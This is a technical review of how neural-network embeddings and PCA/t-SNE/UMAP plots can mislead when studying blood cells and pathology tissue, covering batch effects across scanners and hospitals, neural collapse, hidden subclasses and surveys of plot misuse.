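How well a network separates subtypes that share a label depends on how different they look. Yang and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes, using its 20 official groups of similar classes as labels. Bicycles then mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, while buses and trains stayed apart from bicycles. The subclasses separated much better when the labels were random groups of five classes. Subtypes of one kind of white blood cell probably look similar too, so a cluster without visible subclusters is weak evidence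 that a cell type is uniform.

Whether a network kept the subclusters also depended on its type and training settings. ResNet and DenseNet networks kept them, but VGG networks, an older design, did not. Yang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer separates two Gaussian clusters that share a label. The proof requires the number of input values per image to be much larger than the cube of the number of images. With 1,000 images, each would need far more than a billion pixels, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

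### Hidden subclasses in skin photographs

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues had already found unlabelled subclasses in medical images in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020). They trained networks on broad labels, reduced the penultimate-layer features with UMAP, and clustered the images within each class. They compared the clusters with subclass labels that the networks had never received. In the table, precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls in the cluster.

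| Broad label | Hidden subclass | Share of the broad class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird | Photographed on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Land bird | Photographed on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond hair | Men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Benign skin lesion | No coloured patch in the photograph | 48% | 99% | 59% |
| Benign skin lesion | Needed a biopsy to diagnose | 23% | 77% | 92% |

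The clustering reached at least these figures in every repeat, except for the biopsy group, which appeared in 70% of repeats. Each rare subclass fell mostly into one cluster, but other images outnumbered it there. At 19% precision and 91% recall, the cluster holding water birds on land would contain about a quarter of all the water birds, and four-fifths of its images would show birds on water. Someone looking at five random images from that cluster might not notice what set it apart.

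The skin lesions are the closest example to cell images. About half of the photographs of benign lesions contained a brightly coloured patch, which made those photographs very easy to classify. The network's AUROC for telling benign from malignant lesions was 0.957 overall, 0.922 for lesions without a patch and 0.875 for those that had needed a biopsy. The clustering therefore separated easy cases from hard ones, which matters clinically, but the most obvious groups in the features reflected how the photographs were taken. A distinct, unlabelled cluster of cells might likewise reflect a single batch of slides.

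Sohoni and colleagues also give an argument for when hidden groups must exist. A network's prediction depends only on its features, so if two subclasses of one class had the same distribution of features, the network would make errors on both at the same rate. Different error rates therefore mean that the features differ. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of lymphocytes from one scanner and 80% from another. Unless the gap is due to sampling error, the features must differ between the scanners, even if a plot shows the two sets of lymphocytes thoroughly mixed. Features can also differ when error rates are equal. Yang and colleagues found subclasses that separated clearly even though the network was equally accurate on them.

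Sohoni and colleagues then used the clusters to train a second network that gave priority to the worst-performing cluster. Accuracy on the worst bird subclass rose from 63% to 76%. On skin lesions there was essentially no improvement, so finding a subclass doesn't guarantee that a team can fix the errors on it.

### When features collapse, and on which images

Several of these experiments relied on neural collapse. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured it separately on training and test images. They divided the average squared distance between an image and its class mean by the average squared distance between the class means and the overall mean. Zero means complete collapse. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks from scratch on five standard image sets until the training loss was almost zero.

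On training images, the ratio fell close to zero in many cases, though some networks, such as VGG on CIFAR-10, kept noticeable variation. On test images, it did not collapse in any case, even when Hui and colleagues let a clustering algorithm choose the centres, so that a misclassified image could count as collapsed onto the wrong class.

With more training images, the test features became tighter and the training features looser. The training features loosened partly because of when training stopped, since a larger dataset takes longer to fit. The tightening of the test features helps to explain an apparent conflict with Galanti, György and Hutter, who had reported in 2021 that collapse does extend to new images. Hui and colleagues use "collapse" only when the variation disappears with further training on a fixed number of images. Both groups can be right if the test variation shrinks as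 the dataset grows but never vanishes for a dataset of a given size.

In December 2025, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues reported much less collapse, even on training data, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They suspected that collapse was the reason refitting only a network's final layer often improves its accuracy on rare groups, and they tested this on two sets of photographs (birds and celebrity faces) and two sets of text. The collapse score dropped in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Scores on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. After seeing these results, the researchers gave up their hypothesis.

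Differences in method help reconcile these results. Hui and colleagues trained networks from scratch until the loss was tiny, while Hill and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on large general datasets. The bird photographs Hill and colleagues used are also known to include wrong labels, which are hard to fit.

They also measured different features. Hill and colleagues' ResNet-50 features have 100,352 entries, or 2,048 times 49, which suggests that they used the features from before the network averages each one over a 7 by 7 grid of image positions. The standard final layer receives only the averages, so training puts less pressure on the network to remove variation in where a bird stands from the earlier features. The averaged features might have collapsed further. I expect this explains only part of the difference, but the paper doesn't report a comparison that would settle it.

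Most cell classifiers resemble the networks of Hill and colleagues more than those of Hui and colleagues, because cell researchers usually fine-tune an existing network and stop fairly early. Full collapse is therefore probably uncommon in published cell plots, and partial collapse on the training images is more likely. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce collapse in practice. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) finds that the features of a class draw together, but its "connectomes", which the paper models on maps of brain activity, become more variable.

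Collapse is also a poor predictor of how well a network works on new images. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same network with three optimisation methods, the training features collapsed each time, but test accuracy differed notably. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) reports that a network still did well on new images when a penalty during training prevented collapse. A team that compares two cell classifiers by how tight their training clusters are could easily pick the worse one.

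Tight clusters may make a network less useful for later tasks. Hui and colleagues trained a network to tell animals from objects, saved it at several points, and then retrained each saved version to recognise eight specific classes. The versions with more collapsed clusters were less accurate after retraining. They had also trained for longer on the first task, so collapse itself may not be the cause. It is still a plausible one, since a network that puts every animal at nearly the same point has less information left for telling cats from horses. This is a reason to be careful about using a network trained only on "diseased" and "healthy" labels to study cell types, although some information about cell type can survive, as it did in the leukaemia network of Sidhom and colleagues.

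### A feature the network uses and the plot omits

The stain example showed that PCA can miss a difference between cell types if an encoder never trained on them. PCA can also miss a feature that a network trained on and computes perfectly, if the feature has too little variance in the embeddings. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using synthetic data for which they knew exactly what the network had to compute.

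Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, and the network had two separate outputs. The easy output was the value of one entry in the list. The hard output was whether an odd number of four other entries were ones, which is difficult to learn because no single entry helps predict the answer. After training, the network got both outputs right on every held-out example.

In a plot of the first two principal components of the penultimate features, the points form two clusters that match the easy feature. Both clusters contain a mix of the hard feature's two values. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but it did no better than chance on the hard feature. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

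Adding more easy features made the hard feature more difficult to see. With one easy feature, the hard one separated along the third principal component, and with four it separated along the sixth. t-SNE did better than PCA when there was only one easy feature, and its plot showed the hard feature. With four easy features, the hard feature was difficult to detect in the t-SNE plot, although the clusters for the easy features were extremely clear.

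The follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer's activations and the hard one about 5%. For a feature with two equally common values, the variance it explains is proportional to the squared distance between the two group means. A tenfold difference in variance is therefore about a 3.2-fold difference in distance. The final layer can make up for this by using weights about 3.2 times as large for the hard feature, which then affects its own output as strongly as the easy feature affects its own.

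Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network used these directions by shifting the features along the line between the two group means for one feature. A large enough shift along the easy direction reversed the easy answer for every example without changing any hard answers. Smaller shifts along the hard direction were enough to reverse every hard answer without changing any easy ones, so a direction that barely shows in a plot can completely control a network's output.

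Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another part arises because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Features present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, even though the network was equally accurate on both. A sign of disease that few cells show may be harder to see in a PCA plot for the same reason.

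### How far this applies to cell images

This result does not always hold. With dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, some optimisation methods eventually gave the hard feature slightly more variance than the easy one. Results were also less predictable for images than for lists of zeros and ones. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in synthetic images. Colour is the easiest, because any single pixel of the object reveals it. Colour dominated the features of plain convolutional networks, but shape dominated those of ResNets. When the researchers added other objects to the image, ResNets also favoured colour and texture.

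For cells, the colour of the stain is easy in this sense and the shape of the nucleus is harder. Which one accounts for more variance in a given encoder probably depends on the type of network and on what else is in the image, so researchers have to measure it. The bias was weaker in the penultimate layer than in the layer before it. The finding is less relevant to a classifier with a single set of labels, because its final layer needs all the differences between those labels and training tends to enlarge them. It is more relevant to networks with several outputs, and perhaps to self-supervised encoders, though these experiments didn't test any.

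The imbalance can also affect classifiers trained later on the network's embeddings. Lampinen and colleagues trained such classifiers to predict a new label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. If leukaemia slides differed in stain from healthy ones, a probe for leukaemia would tend to use whichever signal, disease or stain, was stronger in the embeddings.

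Comparisons between encoders have a similar problem. In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by how they arranged the same set of inputs. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Two cell encoders with nearly identical plots could therefore differ in the ability a pathologist cares about. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. This is a technique for calculating with encrypted data, and the visible numbers need not have any obvious relation to the calculation. Trained networks are not generally like that, but the example shows that the patterns in a network's activations need not, in principle, match what it computes.

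### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Leading components that reproduce a network's behaviour on familiar data may fail to do so on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The task was to close brackets correctly in long sequences with 20 bracket types. They took the internal vectors that determine which earlier brackets the network attends to, projected them onto a few leading directions with a method closely related to PCA, and ran the network with the simplified vectors.

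The simplified network, which used only four directions, made almost the same predictions as the full one on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the full network was still nearly perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. Replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster caused the same kind of failure. A reader who treats every point in a cluster as equivalent is making a similar replacement.

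There are two likely reasons. Friedman and colleagues chose the directions using training sequences, so variation that appears only in new data had no influence on the choice. Some features may also vary too little to appear in the leading directions but still be essential in harder cases. Both reasons could apply to cells. If a team fits PCA to cells from one hospital and projects cells from another onto the same plane, the plot omits any variation at right angles to that plane. The new cells could fall inside the old clusters even though their full features are far from anything in the training data.

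The size of the effect varied. In networks that completed computer code, simplified versions trained on Java matched the full network less well on other programming languages. For one component that helps to copy earlier words, agreement fell from 75% on Java to as low as 61%. But agreement did not visibly drop on Java code with deeper nesting than the network had seen in training. Friedman and colleagues suggest that human-written code contains many overlapping clues, so losing one matters less. Recognising a common cell type may be similar, since size, colour and the shape of the nucleus often indicate the same type. Losing a clue would matter more for a diagnosis that depends on one subtle feature.

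## Audits of cell and tissue embeddings across scanners and hospitals

Two scanners produce slightly different images of the same blood smear. Laboratories also differ in how they prepare, stain and store slides, which changes the colour, sharpness and texture of the images. Biologists call such variation a batch effect. Encoders do not automatically filter out batch effects, so embeddings often contain information about where an image came from as well as what it shows.

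The simplest audit is to take a plot coloured by cell type and recolour the same points by scanner, slide, hospital or patient. This requires a record of each image's origin but no further training. If the points group more clearly by one of these labels than by cell type, the visible structure probably has more to do with how the images were acquired than with biology.

### The same points in different colours

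The clearest published example is an audit of tissue embeddings, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025). It covered ten foundation models, which are large general-purpose encoders, here trained on tissue images. The researchers cut 2,000 small patches from 200 slides, covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and ran t-SNE on each encoder's embeddings. In the resulting plots, the points grouped somewhat by cancer type but generally more strongly by centre, and for an encoder called Phikon-v2 the grouping by centre was almost perfect.

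They also counted neighbours in the full embeddings, which avoids the distortions of t-SNE. Their "robustness index" is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre, counted over the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and Virchow2 was the only encoder to score above 1, at 1.2. A linear classifier on the Phikon-v2 embeddings identified the centre of 99.3% of patches and the cancer type of 83%.

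Some of that 99.3% may come from recognising individual slides, since each slide supplied ten patches and the paper doesn't mention keeping them together when splitting the data. But Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) kept each patient's patches together in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* and still got similar results. Their linear probes were over 90% accurate for most encoders on lung tumours from five sources, and almost perfect on CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph nodes from two Dutch hospitals.

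Kömen and colleagues also measured distances directly. They compared one tumour patch from CAMELYON16 with 1,000 patches from the same slide, 5,000 from other slides at the same hospital and 5,000 from the other hospital. Half of the patches in each set showed tumour. Within the slide, tumour patches were clearly closer to the reference patch than normal ones were. Across slides, the distances for tumour and normal patches overlapped heavily, and tumour patches from the other hospital were about as far away as normal patches from the same hospital. The comparison used only one reference patch, but the results are consistent with the neighbour counts.

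PCA is likely to pick up a signal this strong. For two of the four encoders that Kömen and colleagues examined, a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the source of the lung tumours almost as well with only ten principal components as with the full embeddings. The other two encoders needed 20 to 30 components. Many of the highest-variance components also separated the sources well on their own. These encoders come fairly close to the invented example given earlier, in which stain pushed cell type out of the plot.

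A patch's slide can be identified from its embedding even within a single hospital. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) labelled patches from nine prostate slides, each from a different patient, as benign or as one of the Gleason patterns, which pathologists use to grade prostate cancer. For each of seven encoders, they showed the same t-SNE plot twice, coloured once by tissue label and once by slide. A classifier identified the slide for 81–90% of patches, compared with 11% by chance. Between 55% and 64% of a patch's 50 nearest neighbours came from its own slide.

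The silhouette scores in that study were close to zero, between −0.016 and 0.015 for the tissue labels and between 0.018 and 0.091 for the slides. So embeddings that hardly cluster by slide, on this measure, can still be used to identify the slide nine times out of ten. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) also uses a silhouette score, with hospitals as the groups. The score is a reasonable way to compare encoders, but a low score doesn't mean that the hospital signal is absent.

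Ebbert and Della Corte found that classifiers trained and tested on the same slide were 20 to 27 percentage points more accurate than classifiers tested on a new slide. They attribute the gap to slide-specific signals. Such signals are clear in these data, but some of the gap probably comes from the different mix of tissue on each slide, so the size of the signals' effect on accuracy is uncertain. According to the paper's patch counts, always guessing a slide's most common label would be right about 55% of the time, and a classifier trained on that slide can learn which label is most common. Always guessing Gleason pattern 4 would be right about 46% of the time on average, and four of the seven encoders scored only 47–48% on new slides.

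### Fifteen encoders and four collections of blood cells

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) report the most thorough audit of single-cell embeddings in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*. They tested 15 frozen encoders on four public collections of white blood cell images, using the five cell types common to all four: neutrophils, lymphocytes, monocytes, eosinophils and basophils. They fitted a linear probe to each encoder's embeddings of one collection, Acevedo, and applied it unchanged to the other three.

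On held-out Acevedo images, macro-F1 was between 0.98 and 0.997 for every encoder. On the other collections it was far lower, as these examples show:

| Encoder | Trained on | Acevedo | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | Blood, mainly red cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom-S | Blood, white cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| DINOv2-B | General photographs | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
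| DinoBloom-L | Blood, white cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| Phikon | Tissue | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| ResNet-50 | General photographs | 0.980 | 0.357 | 0.416 | 0.304 |

The paper gives the drop as 34–72%. The scores in its full table imply a slightly wider range, from 29% for RedDino on MLL23 to 75% for a small DINOv2 model on Raabin.

The ranking changed too. DinoBloom-L was the best encoder on Acevedo and on Matek, but only tenth of 15 on MLL23. The rank correlation between Acevedo and MLL23 was 0.27, which isn't very surprising because the 15 encoders' scores on Acevedo differ by less than 0.02. Image size also contributed. Sharma and Tapadiva ran every encoder on images 224 pixels wide, while the DinoBloom models default to 518. At 518 pixels, on a smaller sample, DinoBloom-L's score rose to 0.628, still below RedDino (0.646) and DinoBloom-S (0.698).

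The five cell types are almost perfectly separable in every encoder's Acevedo embeddings, but this is a poor guide to how well the encoder will do elsewhere. The same holds for the other collections. When Sharma and Tapadiva used each collection in turn for training, the encoder that did best on the training collection was not the best on the new collection in 8 of 12 transfers.

The probes did worst on lymphocytes. On MLL23, probes on the two larger DinoBloom models correctly classified only 16–20% of them, compared with 82% for DINOv2-B. The DinoBloom-B probe classified 57% of lymphocytes as neutrophils and another 26% as monocytes. A trained person would seldom mistake a lymphocyte for a neutrophil, because a typical lymphocyte's nucleus is round and a neutrophil's has several lobes. The probes also assigned high confidence to wrong answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy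 grew from 0.4 percentage points on Acevedo to 35 on the other collections.

### A shift that a plot of one collection cannot show

Sharma and Tapadiva looked for the cause of the failure. Artificially changing the stain colours did not reproduce it. The largest effect they could measure was a shift in each feature's average value from one collection to the next.

Such a shift can make a classifier fail while the PCA plot still shows clean clusters. Suppose a probe relies on one feature, with lymphocytes near −2, neutrophils near +2 and the boundary at 0. A new scanner adds 3 to this feature for every cell, so lymphocytes move to +1 and neutrophils to +5. The probe now classifies every cell as a neutrophil. A PCA plot of the new cells alone would look as clean as the old one, because PCA first subtracts the mean. To see the problem, a researcher has to plot both sets of cells together or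 test the old probe on the new cells.

The shift in means seems to explain only part of the drop. Sharma and Tapadiva re-centred and rescaled the features of each new collection. Even when they used the true cell types to calculate the adjustment, macro-F1 rose by only 0.098 on average, while the average loss in their main results was about 0.5. The rest of the drop probably comes from changes that affect some cells or cell types more than others, which no single offset can correct.

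In an appendix, Sharma and Tapadiva tested whether a probe could identify which of four collections a cell came from, using only its embedding. They took 79 images of each cell type from each collection so that the probe couldn't use differences in how common the types are. Across 11 encoders, it identified the right collection 99.7% of the time. When they repeated the test within one cell type at a time, mean accuracy was still 99.0%, against 25% by chance. Lymphocytes from the four collections are therefore almost perfectly separable, even if a plot coloured by cell type shows them as a single group. On the same balanced sample, probes for cell type averaged 89.1%.

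### Scanner, site, stain or the cells themselves

In the appendix, Sharma and Tapadiva call this "scanner identity", but each collection has its own scanner, laboratory, staining, preparation and patients. The probe could be using any of these, or perhaps something as trivial as how tightly the images were cropped. These effects can't be separated with the available data, so Sharma and Tapadiva mostly write of "scanner-associated" shift. They also split the Acevedo images at random rather than by patient, because patient identifiers were not consistently available, so the home scores are probably a little too high.

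Koch and colleagues trained DinoBloom on all of their collections except Acevedo. Sharma and Tapadiva identified one of the training collections, listed only as "LabAnonymous", as MLL23. DinoBloom had therefore been trained on all three of the supposedly new collections, and the audit can't separate the effect of this exposure from the effect of the scanner. If anything, the exposure should have helped, yet DinoBloom-L did poorly on MLL23. This suggests that training on a laboratory's images without labels does not guarantee that a probe trained on another laboratory's images will work on them.

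Tissue studies can partly separate the effect of the scanner from other differences between hospitals. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, made a PCA plot of Phikon-v2 embeddings of lymph-node patches from five Dutch centres. Patches from the three centres that used the same scanner model formed one cluster. The other two centres each used a different scanner, and each formed its own cluster. This suggests that the scanner matters more here than other differences between the centres, although the separation of the last two could also reflect other differences at those sites.

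Rescanning the same slide on several machines isolates the scanner's effect, because the tissue, stain and patient stay the same. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, made this kind of comparison with five scanners and two encoders. The embeddings of the same tissue differed between scanners, and a learned correction reduced the distance by only 16–39%. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, also found scanner bias in a multi-scanner dataset. Scanner differences can do harm even without much loss of accuracy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a study of identical slides in which AUC stayed largely stable across scanners but the reliability of the predicted probabilities changed.

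Batch effects can also come from the cells. In *Cell Type Classification and Unsupervised Morphological Phenotyping From Low-Resolution Images*, Yao, Rochman and Sun (2019) trained a network to distinguish two human cell lines, HEK-293A (from embryonic kidney) and HT1080 (from a tumour), in photographs of culture flasks. Trained on one flask of each line, the network was over 95% accurate on other cells from those flasks. On a pair of flasks grown on another day, it did only slightly better than guessing.

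The same kind of network could also distinguish two flasks of the same cell line with over 95% accuracy. In the original experiment, each flask held a different cell line, so the cell-type labels also identified the flasks. A plot of those cells would look the same whether coloured by cell type or by flask.

Yao and colleagues suspected that the number of cells in each flask was responsible, so they seeded flasks with either 100,000 or 500,000 cells. At both densities, the cells were too sparse to touch much. Networks transferred well between flasks of the same density, even when the flasks were photographed on different days, but not between densities. Training on both densities solved the problem. The main cause was therefore a real change in the shape of the cells, not the microscope or the date, and no correction for colour or brightness would have removed it. Training on two or three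 pooled pairs of flasks of uncontrolled density also raised accuracy on new flasks, to as much as 80%.

They also tried using PCA to find groups within a cell line. The clusters mostly reflected whether each cell was oriented northwest to southeast or northeast to southwest, which has no biological meaning in a flask. A plot coloured by cell type or hospital would not have revealed this, because recolouring can only test explanations based on variables that someone has recorded.

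### When the hospital colours mix

Several teams have tried to remove these signals, partly using plots to judge whether they succeeded. Filiot and colleagues trained existing encoders further to make them less sensitive to scanner and stain. They measured the result with the adjusted Rand index, which compares clusters with labels and is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Before the extra training, clusters of Phikon-v2 embeddings scored 0.46 against medical centre and 0.00 against presence of metastasis. Afterwards, the scores were 0.01 and 0.67. This is much better evidence than the plots alone, because the extra training included no data from the five centres tested and the team computed the clusters from the full embeddings. But clustering finds only the main divisions in the data, so a score of 0.01 doesn't show that the centre signal has gone.

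In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to remove information about the hospital by translating images into words. Their method, GLMP, groups similar patches within a slide and prompts a general-purpose AI model to describe only the biological features of each group, not stain colour or brightness. A text encoder turns each description into a vector, and each patch's embedding is a weighted average of these vectors.

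In PCA and t-SNE plots of the GLMP embeddings, tumour and normal patches separate fairly well, while patches from different hospitals intermingle. In the same plots for several other encoders, the hospitals separate clearly. Zhang and colleagues infer that hospitals have minimal influence on the GLMP embeddings. However, their linear probes predicted the hospital with 62% accuracy on CAMELYON16, where guessing gives 50%. On lung tumours from three sources, accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

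The paper describes the probe's 62% accuracy as "only slightly above random chance" and the embeddings as largely free of hospital information. This is a large improvement over the other tissue encoders, for which the figure was at least 99.8% on CAMELYON16. But 62% still indicates a real, if weak, hospital signal that the plots did not show. Asking the AI model to describe the stain as well made the hospital much easier to predict, which supports the claim that the wording of the request filters out hospital information.

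### Present in the embedding, but not necessarily used

A PCA plot can show both clear cell-type clusters and a strong scanner signal. For example, if lymphocytes sit at −2 on the horizontal axis and monocytes at +2, while cells from one scanner sit at −3 on the vertical axis and cells from another at +3, the plot has four groups. Colouring the points by cell type shows a clean split between left and right, and colouring them by scanner shows an equally clean split between top and bottom. A classifier trained on all four groups can label every cell correctly from the horizontal axis alone.

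Suppose the colours stand for leukaemia and healthy, and that every leukaemia slide came from the first scanner and every healthy slide from the second. Only two groups remain, at opposite corners. A classifier can separate them perfectly by disease, by scanner or by a mixture of both. If it relies on the scanner, it has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. The plot can't rule this out, because it looks the same whether it is coloured by diagnosis or by scanner. The leukaemia study by Sidhom and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, since all of its patients from before 2018 had the disease.

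Kömen and colleagues created the problem deliberately by training linear probes to detect tumour in CAMELYON16 patches and varying how closely the label went with the hospital. In the most extreme version, all tumour patches came from one hospital and all normal patches from the other, and the test set had the opposite arrangement. Accuracy fell from over 90% with balanced training data to below the 50% expected from guessing, because the probes had learned to recognise the hospital. Accuracy also dropped significantly when the association was only partial, with tumour in five-sixths of one hospital's patches and one-sixth of the other's. Standard methods of evening out the stain colours helped, but accuracy in the extreme case stayed below 50%.

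In a similar test, Zhang and colleagues found that the AUC of the other encoders fell nearly to zero, so the probes ranked almost every normal patch above almost every tumour patch. GLMP's performance stayed almost perfect on CAMELYON16. On the lung tumours it also dropped, but GLMP was the only method to stay above an AUC of 0.5.

Defenders of these encoders can argue that recording the scanner is harmless if the classifier ignores it, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. An encoder trained without labels is supposed to capture whatever differs between images, and a linear classifier can assign zero weight to the directions that carry the scanner signal. A probe could identify the hospital from Virchow2 embeddings with 99.98% accuracy, yet when Zhang and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on Virchow2 embeddings of one hospital's patches and tested it on the other's, it reached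 an AUC of 0.993. A classifier using GLMP embeddings, which contain far less hospital information, reached 0.971.

In the analysis by Filiot and colleagues, Phikon-v2's clusters had no relation to metastasis, and its PCA plot mainly separated the scanners. Yet in the test by Zhang and colleagues, a tumour classifier built on the same encoder transferred between hospitals with an AUC of 0.980, so judging Phikon-v2 by its plot would have badly underestimated it. In the prostate benchmark, HistoEncoder had the strongest slide signal and was also the most accurate on new slides, although its larger patches gave it an advantage.

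These results are compatible with the failures in the confounded experiments. A classifier trained on one hospital's slides can't learn to use the hospital as a cue, because it is the same for every training image. The hospital signal can then cause errors only by shifting new images across the decision boundary, as may have happened to the lymphocytes in MLL23. But if the hospital predicts the label in the training data, using it improves the classifier's fit to that data.

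There is also some evidence that classifiers use acquisition signals in less extreme conditions. De Jong and colleagues examined patches for which a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the wrong cancer type. With Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours of the wrong type came from the patch's own medical centre over 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. This result doesn't carry over directly to linear classifiers, because a nearest-neighbour classifier relies on overall distance and can't ignore the centre. The patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the centre were also harder for a linear classifier, but they may just have been difficult images.

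The blood-cell audit gives mixed evidence on this point. A probe's accuracy at identifying the collection did not predict which encoders lost the most accuracy on other collections (the correlation was −0.09), but this is weak evidence because the collection was almost perfectly identifiable for every encoder. When Sharma and Tapadiva removed the three directions that best separated the collections and refitted the probes, macro-F1 rose by an average of 0.063 on the other collections and did not fall on Acevedo. The original probes therefore probably relied somewhat on those directions.

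However, removing a hospital signal isn't always safe. De Jong and colleagues point out that hospitals treat different groups of patients, so the directions that identify a hospital may also carry information about disease. Readers of a published plot would often learn more from a table of how many patients with each diagnosis came from each scanner and hospital than from a second colouring, because the table shows whether a shortcut was available to the classifier.

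## How researchers use and read these plots

The harm a misleading plot does depends on what researchers conclude from it, which data visualisation specialists have studied. For *Dimensionality Reduction in the Wild* (2012), Sedlmair, Brehmer and colleagues interviewed 24 data analysts. More recently, researchers have counted citations, read published papers closely and tested what people see. None of these studies samples diagnostic cell imaging separately, though some include biology.

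In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count of research citing dimensionality reduction methods, such as PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. They found 21,249 publications from 2013 to 2023 that cited at least one of 78 papers that each introduced such a method. The count excludes computer science, mathematics and engineering, as well as publications they could not assign to a field. Biology had the most publications and medicine the third most. UMAP was among the three most cited methods only in those two fields.

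Cashman and colleagues also read 71 papers closely: 20 from biology, 20 from chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics. They drew these at random from papers with more than five citations, an easily available PDF and at least one plot. PCA was by far the most common method in this sample. The citation counts probably understate its use, because PCA is so old that many authors don't cite a source for it.

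### Confirming and exploring with the same plot

Cashman and colleagues found that researchers sometimes used such plots to explore, as textbooks describe. They noticed a pattern, formed a hypothesis and tested it by other means. More often, they used the plot itself as the test. In a study of honey, for example, researchers measured samples with an electronic "tongue", applied PCA, and took the separation of flower types in the plot as confirmation that the device could identify which flower a honey came from. Cashman and colleagues doubt that a projection suits this purpose, since it discards information, and suggest training a classifier on all the measurements instead.

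Another of their examples shows how hard it can be for this kind of test to fail. A team studying three species of turmeric reported, without printing the plot, that PCA could not separate them clearly. The team blamed the large variation in the data and switched to a method that uses the species labels, and that method did separate them. Switching may well have been right, but if researchers print the plots that show separation and replace the ones that don't, readers will almost always see separation.

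In biology, researchers typically checked that a plot showed known differences before they used it to explore. One team made a t-SNE plot of lung cells and checked that abnormal tissue separated from normal tissue, and that cell types separated too, which gave them confidence in the layout. They then recoloured the same points by the activity of two proteins and saw high levels of both in one cell type from scarred lungs. This gave them a hypothesis, and they analysed those cells further.

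Using a PCA plot to form a hypothesis after a first check is reasonable if the check could have failed and the researchers test the hypothesis elsewhere. A supervised cell classifier almost always passes the first check on its training images. A reader who trusts the layout because it passed may also trust a second colouring, such as disease severity, that the check did not test.

### What the surveys count as misuse

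In 65% of the 71 papers, researchers compared clusters with one another, and in 48% they gave meaning to the axes or to regions of the plot. Cashman and colleagues describe misuse as common, without giving an overall rate. Their examples include:

- reading the distance between clusters in projections that do not preserve it;
- treating the axes or quadrants of a t-SNE or UMAP plot as meaningful;
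- looking for clusters with PCA;
- running statistical tests on the projected coordinates.

Cashman and colleagues warn that clusters in a PCA plot may not be clusters in the full data. The warning applies to a tight clump, whose points may lie far apart in the dimensions that PCA dropped, but not to a gap, which also exists in the full space.

They object to statistical tests because such tests reuse the data that determined the components. This is a serious problem if the groups come from clusters in the plot. If the researchers chose the groups beforehand, and neither PCA nor the encoder used them, a test is generally sound, because shuffling the group labels would leave every coordinate unchanged. That condition fails for images used to train a supervised encoder, because the encoder has already used their labels.

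Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, defined misuse more systematically. They searched visualisation journals and conferences for papers since 2008 that propose ways to analyse data visually, and kept 136 of the 312 they found. t-SNE appeared in 75 of these and UMAP in 31. They then matched seven tasks to the methods that earlier evaluations favoured, where MDS is multidimensional scaling:

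| Task | Example with cells | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Find neighbours | Which cells resemble this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Find outliers | Does any cell belong to no group? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Find clusters | Is there a group that nobody labelled? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Compare distances between points | How different are these two cells? | PCA, MDS |
| Judge the separation of coloured classes | How far apart are lymphocytes and monocytes? | PCA, MDS |
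| Compare distances between clusters | Which cell types are most alike? | PCA, MDS |
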